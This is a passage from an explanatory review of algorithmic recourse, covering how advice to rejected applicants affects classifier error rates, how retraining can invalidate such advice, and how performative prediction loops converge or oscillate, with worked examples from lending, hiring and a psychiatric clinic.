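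The error rates before and after recourse with Wachter and colleagues' method were:

| | Census | HELOC | Give Me Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.27 → 0.40 | 0.17 → 0.05 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.18 → 0.76 | 0.29 → 0.45 | 0.18 → 0.06 |
| Neural network (layers of 8 and 16) | 0.16 → 0.38 | 0.27 → 0.44 | 0.06 → 0.06 |

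Most of the Census and HELOC results match the theory's predictions, but some of the Census figures need another explanation. With an optimal classifier, the error rate in the compliant case cannot exceed 50%, because everyone the firm accepts has at least even odds. The error rate of 0.76 for naive Bayes means that its advice sent people to places where their chances were still poor according to the reference model. This is a fault in the classifier's boundary, separate from the general tendency of advice to move people towards uncertainty.

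The opposite seems to have happened with the gradient-boosted trees. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that the exceptions may come from classifiers whose rejections were little better than guesses. That explanation does not fit this model well. About 24% of the people in the data have high incomes, and with an overall error rate of 15%, more than four-fifths of the model's rejections must have been correct. A likelier reason is that the advice took people far past a 50% chance of a high income. A tree model's score changes in jumps, so the accepted profile that requires the least change can be one that usually belongs to high earners, much as the degree took applicants from 20% to 80%.

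If the advice got everyone accepted, an error rate of 5% means about 95% of them ended up as high earners. Small changes to people's records are unlikely to do this, so the result probably reflects how generous the compliant assumption can be more than the benefits of recourse. With the two other methods of generating advice, the same classifier's average error rose slightly in one case and more than doubled in the other, though both estimates were very noisy.

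Give Me Credit is different because about 93% of its borrowers belong to the favourable class. Accepting everyone would give an error rate of 7%, while logistic regression started at 17%. At least 10 percentage points of that error must have come from rejecting good borrowers, so most of the model's rejections were wrong, and advice that reversed them was bound to help. Fokkema and colleagues caution that the class imbalance makes their estimates for this dataset too noisy to confirm the improvement, and the starting figure for naive Bayes is particularly uncertain. But a lender whose model rejects mostly good borrowers may well become more accurate by giving recourse.

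### Raising the bar in advance

A firm that knows it will have to give recourse can choose its classifier to account for how people will respond. Suppose people follow the advice only if they are within some distance D of the boundary. With a linear classifier, the firm can cancel the effect of the advice by moving the boundary a distance D in the direction that makes acceptance harder, just as it could raise the GitHub cutoff from 10 weeks to 16. But the firm then rejects some good applicants at first and tells them what to change to be accepted.

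In the defiant case, Fokkema and colleagues prove that the lowest error rate the firm can reach is the same with recourse as without it. This holds when the firm can always find a classifier in its chosen family that exactly cancels the effect of the advice. The firm reaches that error rate by moving the decision boundary so that it accepts the same people as before. Everyone is slightly worse off, because some of those people have had to make changes that didn't improve their qualifications and the firm has had to run a recourse system. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023), a summary for general readers, describes a lender protecting its accuracy in this way by making loans harder to get.

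In the compliant case, the same move can reduce the error rate because the extra work makes some people qualified. In the example with two test scores, suppose people will raise their total by up to 1.5 points to be accepted, so the firm raises the required total from 0 to 1.5. About 182 people in every 1,000 have totals between the old requirement and the new one, and 51 of them are unqualified. Once they all reach 1.5, where the chance of being qualified is 88%, about 22 are unqualified. The overall error rate falls from 12.4% to about 9.5%. With a required total of 1.2, it is slightly lower, at about 9.3%, as Shrivastava and colleagues' result on the best cutoff would suggest.

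Of the 182 people who have to do extra work to reach a total of 1.5, 131 were already qualified. Nobody the old rule rejected gets in. Recourse is supposed to be justified by the help it gives rejected applicants, but here it has made the firm's decisions more accurate without helping any of them.

### How far the case against recourse goes

Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and needs rethinking. They think a practice should be beneficial nearly all the time before firms adopt it widely, so they do not accept individual successes as a defence. This standard is demanding, and their result depends a good deal on what counts as a benefit.

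The error rate counts rejecting an unqualified person as a success, although neither she nor the firm benefits. Suppose a lender gains £1,000 from each loan that is repaid and loses £1,000 on each default, so that it breaks even on people with a 50% chance of repaying. It rejects 100 applicants who each have a 20% chance, and earns nothing. If all 100 actually become 50% likely to repay and get loans, 50 repay and 50 default, and the lender again earns nothing. Its mistakes have risen from 20 rejected applicants who would have repaid to 50 defaults, but it is no worse off, and 50 people have loans they will repay. If the 100 applicants instead game the model and get loans without becoming more likely to repay, 20 repay and 80 default, and the lender loses £60,000.

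The comparison has the same result with other gains and losses, as long as the lender sets its cutoff where it breaks even. Gaming costs the lender money, whereas the harm in the compliant case comes largely from how the error rate counts mistakes. But the 50 borrowers who default are also hurt, as Fokkema points out, and all 100 have spent effort on the change. Fokkema and colleagues note that counting this effort would make recourse look even worse. They also accept that the conclusions might change if the firm and the applicants had different losses, which seems more realistic.

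The compliant result also requires advice that stops at the boundary. Suppose the advice raises a rejected person's true chance of a good outcome from p to τ. Rejecting her was a mistake with probability p, and accepting her afterwards is a mistake with probability 1 − τ. If she starts at 20%, she therefore has to get above 80% before accepting her is less likely to be a mistake than rejecting her was. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the user choose how confident the model should be in the new decision and looks for the smallest change that achieves it. The paper reports that virtually all earlier methods look only for a change of decision, so the boundary assumption describes most of the field fairly well.

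Some existing methods send people further past the decision boundary, usually because they look for profiles that resemble real people. Fokkema and colleagues argue that these methods preserve accuracy only by luck, since they ignore the chance of being qualified. Advice that deliberately aims for a higher chance avoids this objection if the model's confidence matches people's true chances after they act. It does not reduce the errors caused by gaming, because in the defiant case the probability of a mistake is 1 − p wherever the advice sends people.

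Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, reach almost the opposite result by assuming that a person's features fully determine whether she is qualified. Suppose everyone who scores at least 60 on a hiring test can do the job and nobody below 60 can. The firm does not know this and sets its cutoff at 63, and people can really improve by up to 5 points. Everyone between 58 and 63 then improves to 63 and is qualified, while everyone below 58 is correctly rejected. The firm makes no mistakes despite its wrong cutoff. Improvement cannot move people into a range of scores where their qualification is uncertain, because the assumption rules out any such range.

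The experiments by Attias and colleagues included the same Census data. They treated a decision tree that fitted the whole dataset perfectly as the truth, and trained neural networks to approximate it. When they penalised wrongful acceptances more heavily in training, the networks made more errors at first, but the errors fell sharply once rejected people could improve, and reached zero in some experiments. With ordinary training, the gains and losses from people's movements mostly cancelled out. A cautious cutoff therefore seems to matter as much as the improvement itself. However, treating the tree as always correct leaves out the uncertainty that Fokkema and colleagues' result depends on.

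Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, allow for some of that uncertainty, such as a weak student who is lucky with the exam questions. If this noise is limited and the data's distribution meets some assumptions, they can construct classifiers that reach the lowest error possible under the noise, whereas ordinary learning only gets close to it. Improvement can therefore still help a cautious firm when outcomes are somewhat unpredictable.

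All of these favourable results assume that people really improve. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), which models users and institutions adapting to each other, instead allows for manipulation after recourse. It finds that recourse can lead to full improvement and fairly good results for everyone involved, but it assumes that institutions giving recourse can also detect cheating.

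A firm without such detection would need to know what share of the people who follow its advice really improve. Suppose that half of the 100 loan applicants do, and the other half still have a 20% chance of repaying. If the advice raises the first group's chance only to 50%, the lender breaks even on that group and loses £30,000 on the others. To break even overall, it would have to demand changes that raise the first group's chance to 80%.

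## Why retraining can cancel the advice

A firm that notices its model making more mistakes will usually refit it on newer data, and the refitted model may reject people who followed the firm's advice. König and colleagues work out when this happens in a single round of advice, action and refitting. They keep the cutoff fixed, so any new rejection comes from a change in the scores.

### What refitting does to a score

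Let L be 1 if a person is qualified and 0 if she is not. A superscript p marks her features and outcome after she has acted on the advice. A superscript m marks the mixture of old and new records that the firm uses to refit its model:

P(Lᵐ, Xᵐ) = α P(L, X) + (1 − α) P(Lᵖ, Xᵖ | rejected at first)

The weight α is the share of old records. The rest come from people the firm rejected who then followed the advice. After refitting, the firm accepts a profile x (a particular set of features) if P(Lᵐ = 1 | Xᵐ = x) is at least t. König and colleagues assume that both the old and new models get these probabilities exactly right, so none of the failures they find comes from too little data.

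They call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the refitted model accepts every profile that the old model accepted, whatever the value of α. This requirement is strict because it must hold whether 1% or 90% of the records come from people who acted on the advice. It also protects people who already had an accepted profile without acting on advice. Scores may change, as long as no accepted profile becomes a rejected one. Performative stability is stricter still, because it requires refitting to leave the whole model unchanged.

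Whether a profile stays accepted depends on who joins it. Suppose the old model gives profile x a score of h(x), and people who reach x by following the advice have a chance q(x) of being qualified. If these newcomers make up a share w of the records with profile x, the refitted score is a weighted average:

hᵐ(x) = (1 − w) h(x) + w q(x)

When q equals h, the score stays the same however many people act. When q is below the cutoff t, the score falls below t as soon as w exceeds (h − t)/(h − q). In the earlier hiring example, h was 0.8, q was 0.2 and t was 0.6, so the limit was one third. This is why 100 people who ran the script could join the group of 200 GitHub users without pushing the score below the cutoff, but 101 could not.

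A profile that scores exactly t has no such margin, so even a few newcomers are enough to cancel the advice if they are less likely than t to be qualified. Counterfactual explanations usually lead people to profiles like these.

König and colleagues state the general condition in terms of information. Once the firm knows a person's new profile, learning whether she acted on advice must not help it predict whether she is qualified:

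P(Lᵖ = 1 | Xᵖ = x, acted) = P(Lᵖ = 1 | Xᵖ = x, did not act)

They prove that refitting leaves the scores of all accepted profiles unchanged if and only if this condition holds. Advice can also remain valid when the condition fails, because a score may rise, or fall but stay above the cutoff.

Fokkema and colleagues' compliant case meets the condition by assumption, because newcomers have the same chance of being qualified as the people they join. The advice makes the model less accurate, but refitting would not cancel it. In their defiant case, newcomers at the boundary have a less than even chance of being qualified, and refitting does cancel the advice.

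### How an action can carry information

A causal graph makes it easier to see when the condition fails. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The running example has the graph

degree → skill → GitHub activity

Unrecorded influences on a variable, called noise, also have arrows leading into it. An intervention sets a variable from outside and removes the arrows leading into it. For example, do(degree) means giving someone a degree, which affects her skill and, through it, her GitHub activity. Intervening on GitHub activity changes nothing else in this graph, because influence does not run backwards along an arrow.

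König and colleagues draw a larger graph that contains a person's features before the advice, her features afterwards and the action in between. They assume that no unrecorded factor influences several of the variables at once. Under this assumption, they prove that the action can carry extra information about the outcome in only two ways:

- The advice changes an effect feature. The feature then reflects the action, when it used to reflect the outcome.
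- The decision or the advice depends on an effect feature, even if the advice changes only causes. The old value of that feature may have indicated hidden traits that still influence the outcome.

If neither applies, the advice is performatively valid. If one does, the advice may fail, depending on the numbers.

### Changing the answers in an examination

One of König and colleagues' examples isolates the harm from changing an effect feature. A psychiatric clinic has to decide whether a patient on a locked ward may go out for the day, so it predicts whether she will be safe from self-harm. It knows a long-term score C, which reflects her general condition, and a score E from a short examination of her mood that day. The equations are

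Y = C + U

E = Y + V

Y measures how safe she is, and the outcome is favourable if Y is at least 0. (König and colleagues describe Y as a risk, but higher values are better in their equations.) U stands for unrecorded influences on the day, such as the weather, and V stands for the examiner's choice of questions. C, U and V are independent standard normal variables.

A patient's chance of a favourable outcome is therefore Φ((C + E)/√2). With a cutoff of 50%, the clinic discharges her if C + E is at least 0.

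A patient with C = −1 and E = −1 has about an 8% chance, so the clinic refuses her. It could tell her that an examination score of 1 would have been enough, because her total would then be 0. She returns another day and gives the answers that produce a 1. Her answers no longer reflect her state, so her real chance depends only on C and is Φ(−1), or about 16%.

Before the advice, 50% of patients with C = −1 and E = 1 were safe. Refitting averages this figure with the newcomers' 16%, so the result is below 50% however few newcomers there are. The clinic therefore refuses her again, along with any patient with the same long-term score who gives those answers sincerely.

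The advice fails in this way for every patient with a negative C, and these patients make up about 80% of those the clinic rejected at first. The others do better. For example, a patient with C = 1 and E = −2 only has to raise her examination score to −1, and her real chance on a new day is 84%. The refitted model accepts her because it relies more on the long-term score.

This calculation assumes that the weather and the questions change from day to day. If these unrecorded influences stayed the same, the advice would fail for every rejected patient, because someone who changes only her answers would keep the same below-cutoff chance she had when the clinic rejected her.

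### When a real improvement is not enough

The other example is more worrying because it suggests that even advice about causes isn't always safe. It is a version of the hiring case in which half the applicants have a degree. An unrecorded trait, which König and colleagues call autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant is qualified if her autonomy is above 0.55, or above 0.45 if she has a degree, so having a degree does help make applicants qualified.

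Among applicants without a degree, the qualified ones are active on GitHub and the others are not. Everyone with a degree is active, whatever her autonomy. Out of 1,000 applicants, this gives:

| Profile | Applicants | Qualified | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degree, not active | 275 | 0 | 0% |
| No degree, active | 225 | 225 | 100% |
| Degree, active | 500 | 275 | 55% |

With a cutoff of 50%, the firm rejects only the 275 people in the top row and advises them to earn a degree. All of them have an autonomy of 0.55 or less, and a degree qualifies only those above 0.45, which is 0.10/0.55 of the group, or about 18%. People who already had degrees are 55% likely to be qualified, although they have the same recorded features as those who follow the advice.

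König and colleagues calculate what happens when newcomers make up 20% of the people with this profile. The qualified share is then 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.476. This is below the cutoff, so the refitted model rejects everyone with a degree. (The paper's appendix gives 0.484, but the sum it shows comes to 0.476.)

Fewer newcomers than that can bring the 500 earlier degree holders below the cutoff. The limit (h − t)/(h − q) is about 13.6% of the group, so 79 are enough. These 79 are 29% of the rejected applicants. If the firm adds them to its 1,000 old records, they make up only about 7% of its data.

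If all 275 earn the degree, 50 of them become qualified. The firm then rejects these 50 and the 275 qualified people who had the degree before it gave any advice.

The problem arises because the firm advised people it had rejected for having no GitHub activity, which indicated low autonomy. Once they have a degree, they are active like everyone else, so their GitHub record no longer indicates their low autonomy. In this example, people who take a degree because a model rejected them do differ from earlier graduates, as the opening section suggested they might.

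This qualifies the earlier proof in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) that an optimal model stays accurate when people change only the causes of the outcome. The proof assumes that changes are assigned without regard to people's characteristics, but a firm that gives recourse advises only the people its model has rejected.

The firm could avoid the problem by removing GitHub activity from the model. It would then reject everyone without a degree and advise all 500 of them to earn one. This group includes people with every level of autonomy, so 55% of them would be qualified afterwards, and refitting would change nothing.

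But the model would be much less accurate. The original model's only mistakes are accepting 225 unqualified people with degrees per 1,000 applicants. A model that looks only at degrees makes those mistakes too, and also rejects the 225 qualified people who taught themselves, so its error rate is 45% instead of 22.5%. König and colleagues acknowledge that giving up effect features may greatly reduce accuracy, and that whoever provides the advice may have no control over the model.

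### Two conditions that make advice on causes safe

König and colleagues identify two assumptions under which a firm can keep effect features in its model and still give valid advice, as long as it advises people to change only causes.

One assumption, called resampled noise, is that the unrecorded influences on the outcome and on its effects are drawn afresh after the advice. This fits the weather and the examiner's questions in the clinic example well. When such influences change every day, a bad examination last week doesn't help predict next week's result once the patient's long-term score is known. Autonomy, talent and motivation usually last longer than a day. If autonomy were also drawn afresh, 55% of the new graduates would be qualified, the same share as among the old ones.

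The other assumption, invertible aggregated noise, covers influences that do persist. It requires that all the unrecorded influences can be combined into one quantity that can be calculated from a person's causes and effects. The clinic's equations satisfy this, because E − C always equals U + V.

Suppose a patient has a long-term score C = −1 and an examination score E = −2, so that U + V = E − C = −1. Therapy raises C to 1 and leaves the unrecorded influences U and V unchanged, so E rises to 0 and E − C is still −1. Another patient who has always had C = 1 and E = 0 has the same difference. The clinic learns as much about the unrecorded influences from the first patient's new record as from her old one, so knowing that she followed advice tells it nothing more about them.

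This calculation is impossible in the degree example because everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, so a graduate's record is compatible with any level of autonomy. Linear models with additive or multiplicative noise satisfy the assumption, but many other models do not.

Neither assumption covers an ordinary mixture of the two, in which an applicant's ability persists but her luck changes from one test to the next. Her first result then still helps the firm estimate her ability, even after it has seen her second. Because the first result can affect whether she acted on advice, knowing whether she acted can help predict the outcome, and the guarantee no longer applies.

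### Three definitions of advice

Whether advice avoids effect features depends on how the adviser defines the problem. König and colleagues compare three definitions. In the formulas below, a is a set of interventions, c is their cost and r is the probability of success the adviser requires.

*Counterfactual explanation:* minimise c(x, x′) such that h(x′) ≥ t

*Causal recourse:* minimise c(x, a) such that P(h(Xᵖ) ≥ t | x, do(a)) ≥ r

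*Improvement-focused recourse:* minimise c(x, a) such that P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ r

Wachter and colleagues' method of counterfactual explanation finds a profile that would be accepted, but doesn't account for how one feature affects another. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed causal recourse to correct this. Their example is a bank that grants a loan if a person's salary plus five times her savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings. Under a counterfactual explanation, she would need to raise her salary to $100,000 or her savings to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to her savings.

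Causal recourse can thus find an easier route and avoid advice that would backfire because of a side effect. In another of Karimi and colleagues' examples, farmers move a rice paddy to higher ground to improve its predicted yield. The higher site is also colder, so the prediction may not improve.

Causal recourse still places its constraint on the model's decision, whereas improvement-focused recourse places it on the actual outcome, L. Changing an effect of L never changes L, and the method penalizes every action, so it recommends changing only the causes of L.

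The 2022 paper illustrates the practical difference with the example of a hospital that wants to keep out visitors infected with Covid. In its simulated data, vaccination prevents infection and infection causes symptoms. The hospital's model admits everyone without symptoms. Suppressing symptoms with cough drops is easier than getting vaccinated, so causal recourse recommends cough drops to the visitors the model turns away. The cough drops don't make anyone less infectious, so the model's accuracy among those who follow the advice falls from about 95% to about 5%.

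König and colleagues then refitted this model on 2,000 records from before the advice and 2,000 from after it. The new model rejects unvaccinated visitors whatever their symptoms. The cough drops still get already vaccinated visitors in, but under the example's equations, only about 13% of the visitors the hospital first rejected were vaccinated.

A hospital could promise to honour its old advice after refitting its model. The 2022 paper calls this a "binding commitment to misclassification" when the advice does not lead to improvement, and argues that a firm should instead recommend changes that any accurate model would reward. The degree example shows that this is a little too optimistic, because even an accurate refitted model can reject the 50 people who became qualified by getting the degree.

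Improvement-focused recourse might not have recommended the degree, however. The applicant has only an 18% chance of becoming qualified, so an adviser who requires at least 50% would not suggest it. That would spare her a wasted degree but leave her without recourse.

The adviser needs the full equations behind the data to calculate the 18%. A simpler version of the method needs only the causal graph, and it estimates success from people who match her on the features that the action will not change. Since a degree also changes GitHub activity, this version has to ignore her inactive record. It would estimate her chance at 55%, the average for everyone, and recommend the degree after all.

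### What happened in simulations

König and colleagues tested the three methods on five artificial datasets and one based on real college grades. The artificial datasets differ in the equations that link the variables. The college task is to predict whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The researchers took a causal graph from earlier work, fitted a linear model to real students' records and simulated how students would respond to advice.

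In each case they generated advice for people the model rejected, 5,000 in the artificial settings and 1,000 in the college one, and assumed everyone followed it. They used half of these people to refit the model and measured how many of the other half it accepted. The figures below show the change in the acceptance rate after refitting, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. For the two causal methods, they cover the versions that use the full equations.

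| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise added | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, noise multiplied | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise added | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, noise multiplied | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

In the college setting, the acceptance rate drops by about 80 percentage points for both counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. König and colleagues conclude that both cause severe invalidity, which is true in five of the six settings. The exception is the setting in the fourth row. There, the chance that someone with a given profile was qualified fell by 16 points on average after counterfactual advice, but this hardly affected acceptance, presumably because most scores remained above the cutoff.

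The results for improvement-focused recourse are partly a check on the theory, because the two linear artificial settings and the college setting satisfy the assumption of invertible aggregated noise. The theorem therefore guarantees that refitting will not cancel the advice in those settings. The other three settings are better evidence because the theorem does not apply to them. In the cubic setting, people who followed the advice were on average 21 percentage points more likely to be qualified than others with the same profile.

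Refitting can cancel advice even when nobody's behaviour has changed the data, because two equally accurate models may have slightly different decision boundaries. The 2022 paper measured this effect on a simulated hiring dataset with experience, degrees and three measures of GitHub activity. The original model accepted everyone who followed a counterfactual explanation, but other models of similar accuracy, trained on the same data, accepted only 76% of them. The original model and the others all accepted 98% of people who followed improvement-focused advice with a target of 95%. On the Covid data, the acceptance rate for counterfactual explanations did not fall under the other models.

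Ordinary variation between models could therefore explain some of the drop in the 2025 experiments, but it is unlikely to explain much. König and colleagues also measured the qualified share at each profile directly. In the artificial settings, this share fell by an average of 16 to 97 points among people who followed counterfactual explanations.

### How far the results carry over

In the experiments, a large share of the records, one third, came from after the advice, according to the paper's appendix. The main text gives the mixing weight as α = 1/3, but in the mixture formula above, α is the share of old records, so the value would be 2/3. A firm would have data like this if it rejected half its applicants, all of them followed the advice, and it kept every old record. Performative validity has to hold for every share, but the simulations tried only this one, so they do not show how much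 of the drop would remain if, say, a tenth of the rejected people acted.

König and colleagues also set the effort assigned to each change so that changing the effect feature was always the more attractive option. They did this to make the differences between the methods clearer, since counterfactual explanations and causal recourse would otherwise sometimes have recommended changing causes. The drops of 80 points or more therefore show how badly advice can fail when gaming is the easier option, but they are not an estimate of how often that happens in lending or hiring.

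Each dataset had one cause and one effect. Real applications have many of both, and the easiest advice to follow may combine them, for example by suggesting a short course and a tidier GitHub page. König and colleagues prove that people who change only effects, while the unrecorded influences stay the same, have a chance of success below the cutoff. If people also change causes, their chance may be above or below the cutoff, and no general rule determines which.

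Advice that still works after refitting can also take far more effort to follow. In the 2022 hiring data, improvement-focused recourse with a 95% target required about 100 times as much effort from applicants as causal recourse, on a scale the researchers chose. Almost none of the people who followed causal recourse became qualified, compared with 98% of those who followed improvement-focused recourse.

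The most serious limitation is that the methods were given the correct causal model. In the simulations, the researchers wrote the equations themselves or, for the college data, fitted them to a graph they assumed was right. The 2022 paper acknowledges that such graphs are rarely available. Avasarala and colleagues, who also study advice combined with retraining, assume a known causal model and leave uncertainty about it to future work.

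An improvement-focused method can give bad advice if the firm gets the causal graph wrong. Suppose the firm believes that contributing code on GitHub makes people better programmers, a possibility that Miller and colleagues left open in their hiring example. The method would then treat commits as a cause of skill and could recommend them as a way to become qualified. If the belief is false, applicants who follow this advice become no more skilled, and the refitted model will treat them the same as the people who ran the script.

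## What happens over repeated rounds of advice and retraining

König and colleagues analysed a single round of advice, action and refitting. A firm that refits its model every year uses each new model to judge new applicants, who respond to it, and their responses enter the next year's data.

Suppose 1,000 new people like those in the hiring example apply each year, and the firm fits each model to the previous year's data alone. In the first year, 200 rejected applicants run the script, and the qualified share of active GitHub users falls from 80% to 50%. The second model therefore rejects anyone who has only a GitHub record, so nobody has a reason to run the script. The share returns to 80%, the third model accepts GitHub users again, and rejected applicants resume running the script. Each model fits the previous year's data but is a poor fit for the applicants it scores.

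### When a model changes its own data

Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of such loops in 2020 under the name performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed. The main new concept is a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result when a firm deploys a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data are the same whatever the model. If a firm refits its model from scratch after each round, its next model is

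θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

where the risk is again the average loss. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. A firm can test for stability by collecting data while its model is in use, refitting, and checking whether the new model does any better on those data.

A stable model may not exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the question to the economists Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who asked in 1954 whether a published forecast can still come true if people react to it. They showed that at least one forecast will if the outcome varies continuously with it. The hiring example doesn't meet this condition, because applicants start running the script as soon as the score for GitHub users reaches the cutoff. If the model gives these users 0.8, their qualified share becomes 0.5, and if it gives them 0.5, the share becomes 0.8, so no score is correct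 once applicants have responded to it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining does settle under certain conditions, which involve three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The second quantity, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The third, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves. If

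ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds remove about 99.9% of the distance.

If any one of these assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. They are fairly hard to satisfy in recourse, where moving the cutoff slightly can change many people's decisions at once. Jabbari, for example, notes that his models of competition do not satisfy the usual assumptions about the loss.

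### A score with one feature

An invented example shows both outcomes. Let x be an applicant's GitHub activity, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let y be her skill, also with mean 0. Before anyone games the model, each extra unit of activity goes with one extra unit of skill on average, so the slope is 1. The firm predicts skill as w·x, with no added constant.

Once the firm deploys the slope w, everyone adds a·w to her recorded activity without gaining any skill. The number a measures how strongly people respond. The least-squares slope through the origin is the average of activity times skill, divided by the average of activity squared. The numerator is still 1, because adding the same amount to everyone's activity does not change its average product with skill. The denominator grows from 1 to 1 + a²w². The refitted slope is therefore

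w_new = 1/(1 + a²w²)

Starting from the honest slope, repeated retraining gives:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| a = 3 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.12 | alternates between 0.13 and 0.87 |

With a = 1, the slope overshoots by less each round and settles near 0.68. With a = 3, when a model relies on GitHub activity, people game it so much that the next model gives it almost no weight. People then stop gaming, activity becomes informative again, and the following model relies on it. The slope changes from settling to alternating at a = 2.

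A stable slope of about 0.40 exists even when a = 3, but full retraining overshoots it every time. A firm that moved only halfway to the refitted slope in each round would go from 1 to 0.55, 0.41 and then 0.40, where it would stay. Smaller steps can therefore stabilise a loop that full retraining does not. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which learning also became more stable when the model and the data changed at different speeds.

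Gaming causes the instability. If each added unit of activity raised skill by one unit, the numerator would grow as fast as the denominator, and the refitted slope would be 1 in every round.

The result also depends on the model having no intercept. An intercept would absorb a rise in activity that is the same for everyone, so the slope would stay at 1 and retraining would settle after one round. But some people find gaming easier than others, as the Kenyan experiment showed. Suppose the model has an intercept, and a varies from person to person with standard deviation s, independently of honest activity and skill. The refitted slope is then 1/(1 + s²w²), the same formula as before with s in place of a. The intercept removes only the average response, so differences between people still change the slope when the model is retrained.

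### Why a stable model may not be the best one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a firm collects while using such a model never contradict it. A different model might still make smaller errors once people responded to it. The model with the lowest loss after people respond to it is called performatively optimal.

In the one-feature example, the average squared error after people respond to a slope w is

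(1 − w)² + a²w⁴

plus whatever part of skill activity cannot predict. The first term comes from giving honest activity too little weight and the second from rewarding gaming. With a = 1, the stable slope of 0.68 has an error of 0.32, while the best slope, 0.59, has an error of 0.29.

The firm would not find the better slope by refitting. On data from people who are responding to a slope of 0.68, a slope of 0.59 has an error of 0.33, slightly worse than the model in use. It does better only after the firm deploys it and people game less. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error in this way "steering", as opposed to learning from the data as they are. A lender could also steer in ways that do not help borrowers, for instance by drawing them towards profiles that are easy to predict.

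The stable model differs little from the best one here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal. Retraining that never settles can be even worse. With a = 3, the error alternates between 0.76 and 5.24, whereas a firm that ignored GitHub activity would have an error of 1. The best slope, one third, would give an error of 0.56.

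### Several features and a causal graph

Avasarala and colleagues study the same kind of loop with several features that affect one another. Their model gives each person a score wᵀx, a weighted sum of her features, and has no cutoff. An action a is now a list of changes. It alters her features by Gₓᵀa and her true outcome by G_yᵀa. The matrix Gₓ comes from the causal graph and includes indirect effects, such as the extra savings that follow from a higher income.

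The adviser recommends the action that maximises the predicted score minus the effort, aᵀCa/κ. The matrix C contains the costs of the changes, and κ sets the strength of the response. The solution has a simple form:

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ Gₓ w

When there is only one feature, with a cost of 1, and changing it doesn't affect the true outcome, everyone shifts it by (κ/2)w. This matches the earlier one-feature example with a response strength of κ/2, so full retraining would stop converging at κ = 4.

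For the general case, Avasarala and colleagues apply Perdomo and colleagues' theorem and prove that retraining converges, with high probability and enough data, if

κ < γ/(βΛ), where Λ = ‖C⁻¹‖ (‖Gₓ‖² + ‖Gₓ‖ ‖G_y‖)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix. Actions that take little effort and strong knock-on effects therefore make convergence harder to guarantee. Real improvement, measured by G_y, also counts as a disturbance in the condition, although in the one-feature example improvement at the honest rate leaves the model unchanged. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may still converge when it fails.

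Avasarala and colleagues tested this on two credit datasets, allowing up to 100 rounds of full retraining. For the first, which is semi-synthetic, they generated seven features, including education, income and savings, from equations in earlier work. On it, retraining converged quickly at low response strengths but failed to converge at κ = 5, 10 and 15. On the second dataset, built from the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, retraining converged within a few rounds at every strength tested. When they replaced full refitting with thousands of very small steps, the changes shrank steadily on both datasets, though not always to the target precision.

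The theory guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 0.00000001 on both datasets, so it does little to explain the difference between them. Avasarala and colleagues attribute the low limit to a worst-case estimate of β. A lender could not use that limit to decide whether retraining was safe.

The Taiwan result is also less realistic than it sounds. The original data record whether each client defaulted. Avasarala and colleagues needed a continuous outcome, so they fitted a logistic regression to the defaults and used its predicted probabilities as the truth. This makes the outcome a smooth function of the same six features that the scoring model uses. The changes in outcomes after advice come from an estimated causal graph, not from observed changes in repayment. In the semi-synthetic data, the loan score formula as printed gives income and savings a negative sign, so either the formula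 contains an error or the simulated adviser recommends that borrowers earn less.

A more basic limitation is that the formula for a* does not contain x, so everyone receives the same advice, whatever their starting point, and everyone's features shift by the same amount. An intercept would absorb this shift, but the paper's scoring rule has none. The missing intercept may explain the failures to converge on the loan data. Those failures are therefore weak evidence about lenders, whose models normally have an intercept and whose borrowers respond differently from one another.

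Avasarala and colleagues also compared the stable model with one that ignores people's responses. The stable model had a lower loss, and its advantage grew with κ. It performed almost as well as the best model they found by random search, which suggests that the gap between stable and optimal models is not always large in practice.

### Fifty rounds of simulated advice

In the experiments by Altmeyer and colleagues, advice depended on each person's starting point. In each of 50 rounds, a random 5% of the rejected class received advice and followed it in full, and the researchers then trained the model further on the changed data. Nobody joined or left the population. If each 5% was a share of those still in the rejected class, more than 90% of the people originally in that class had followed advice by the end.

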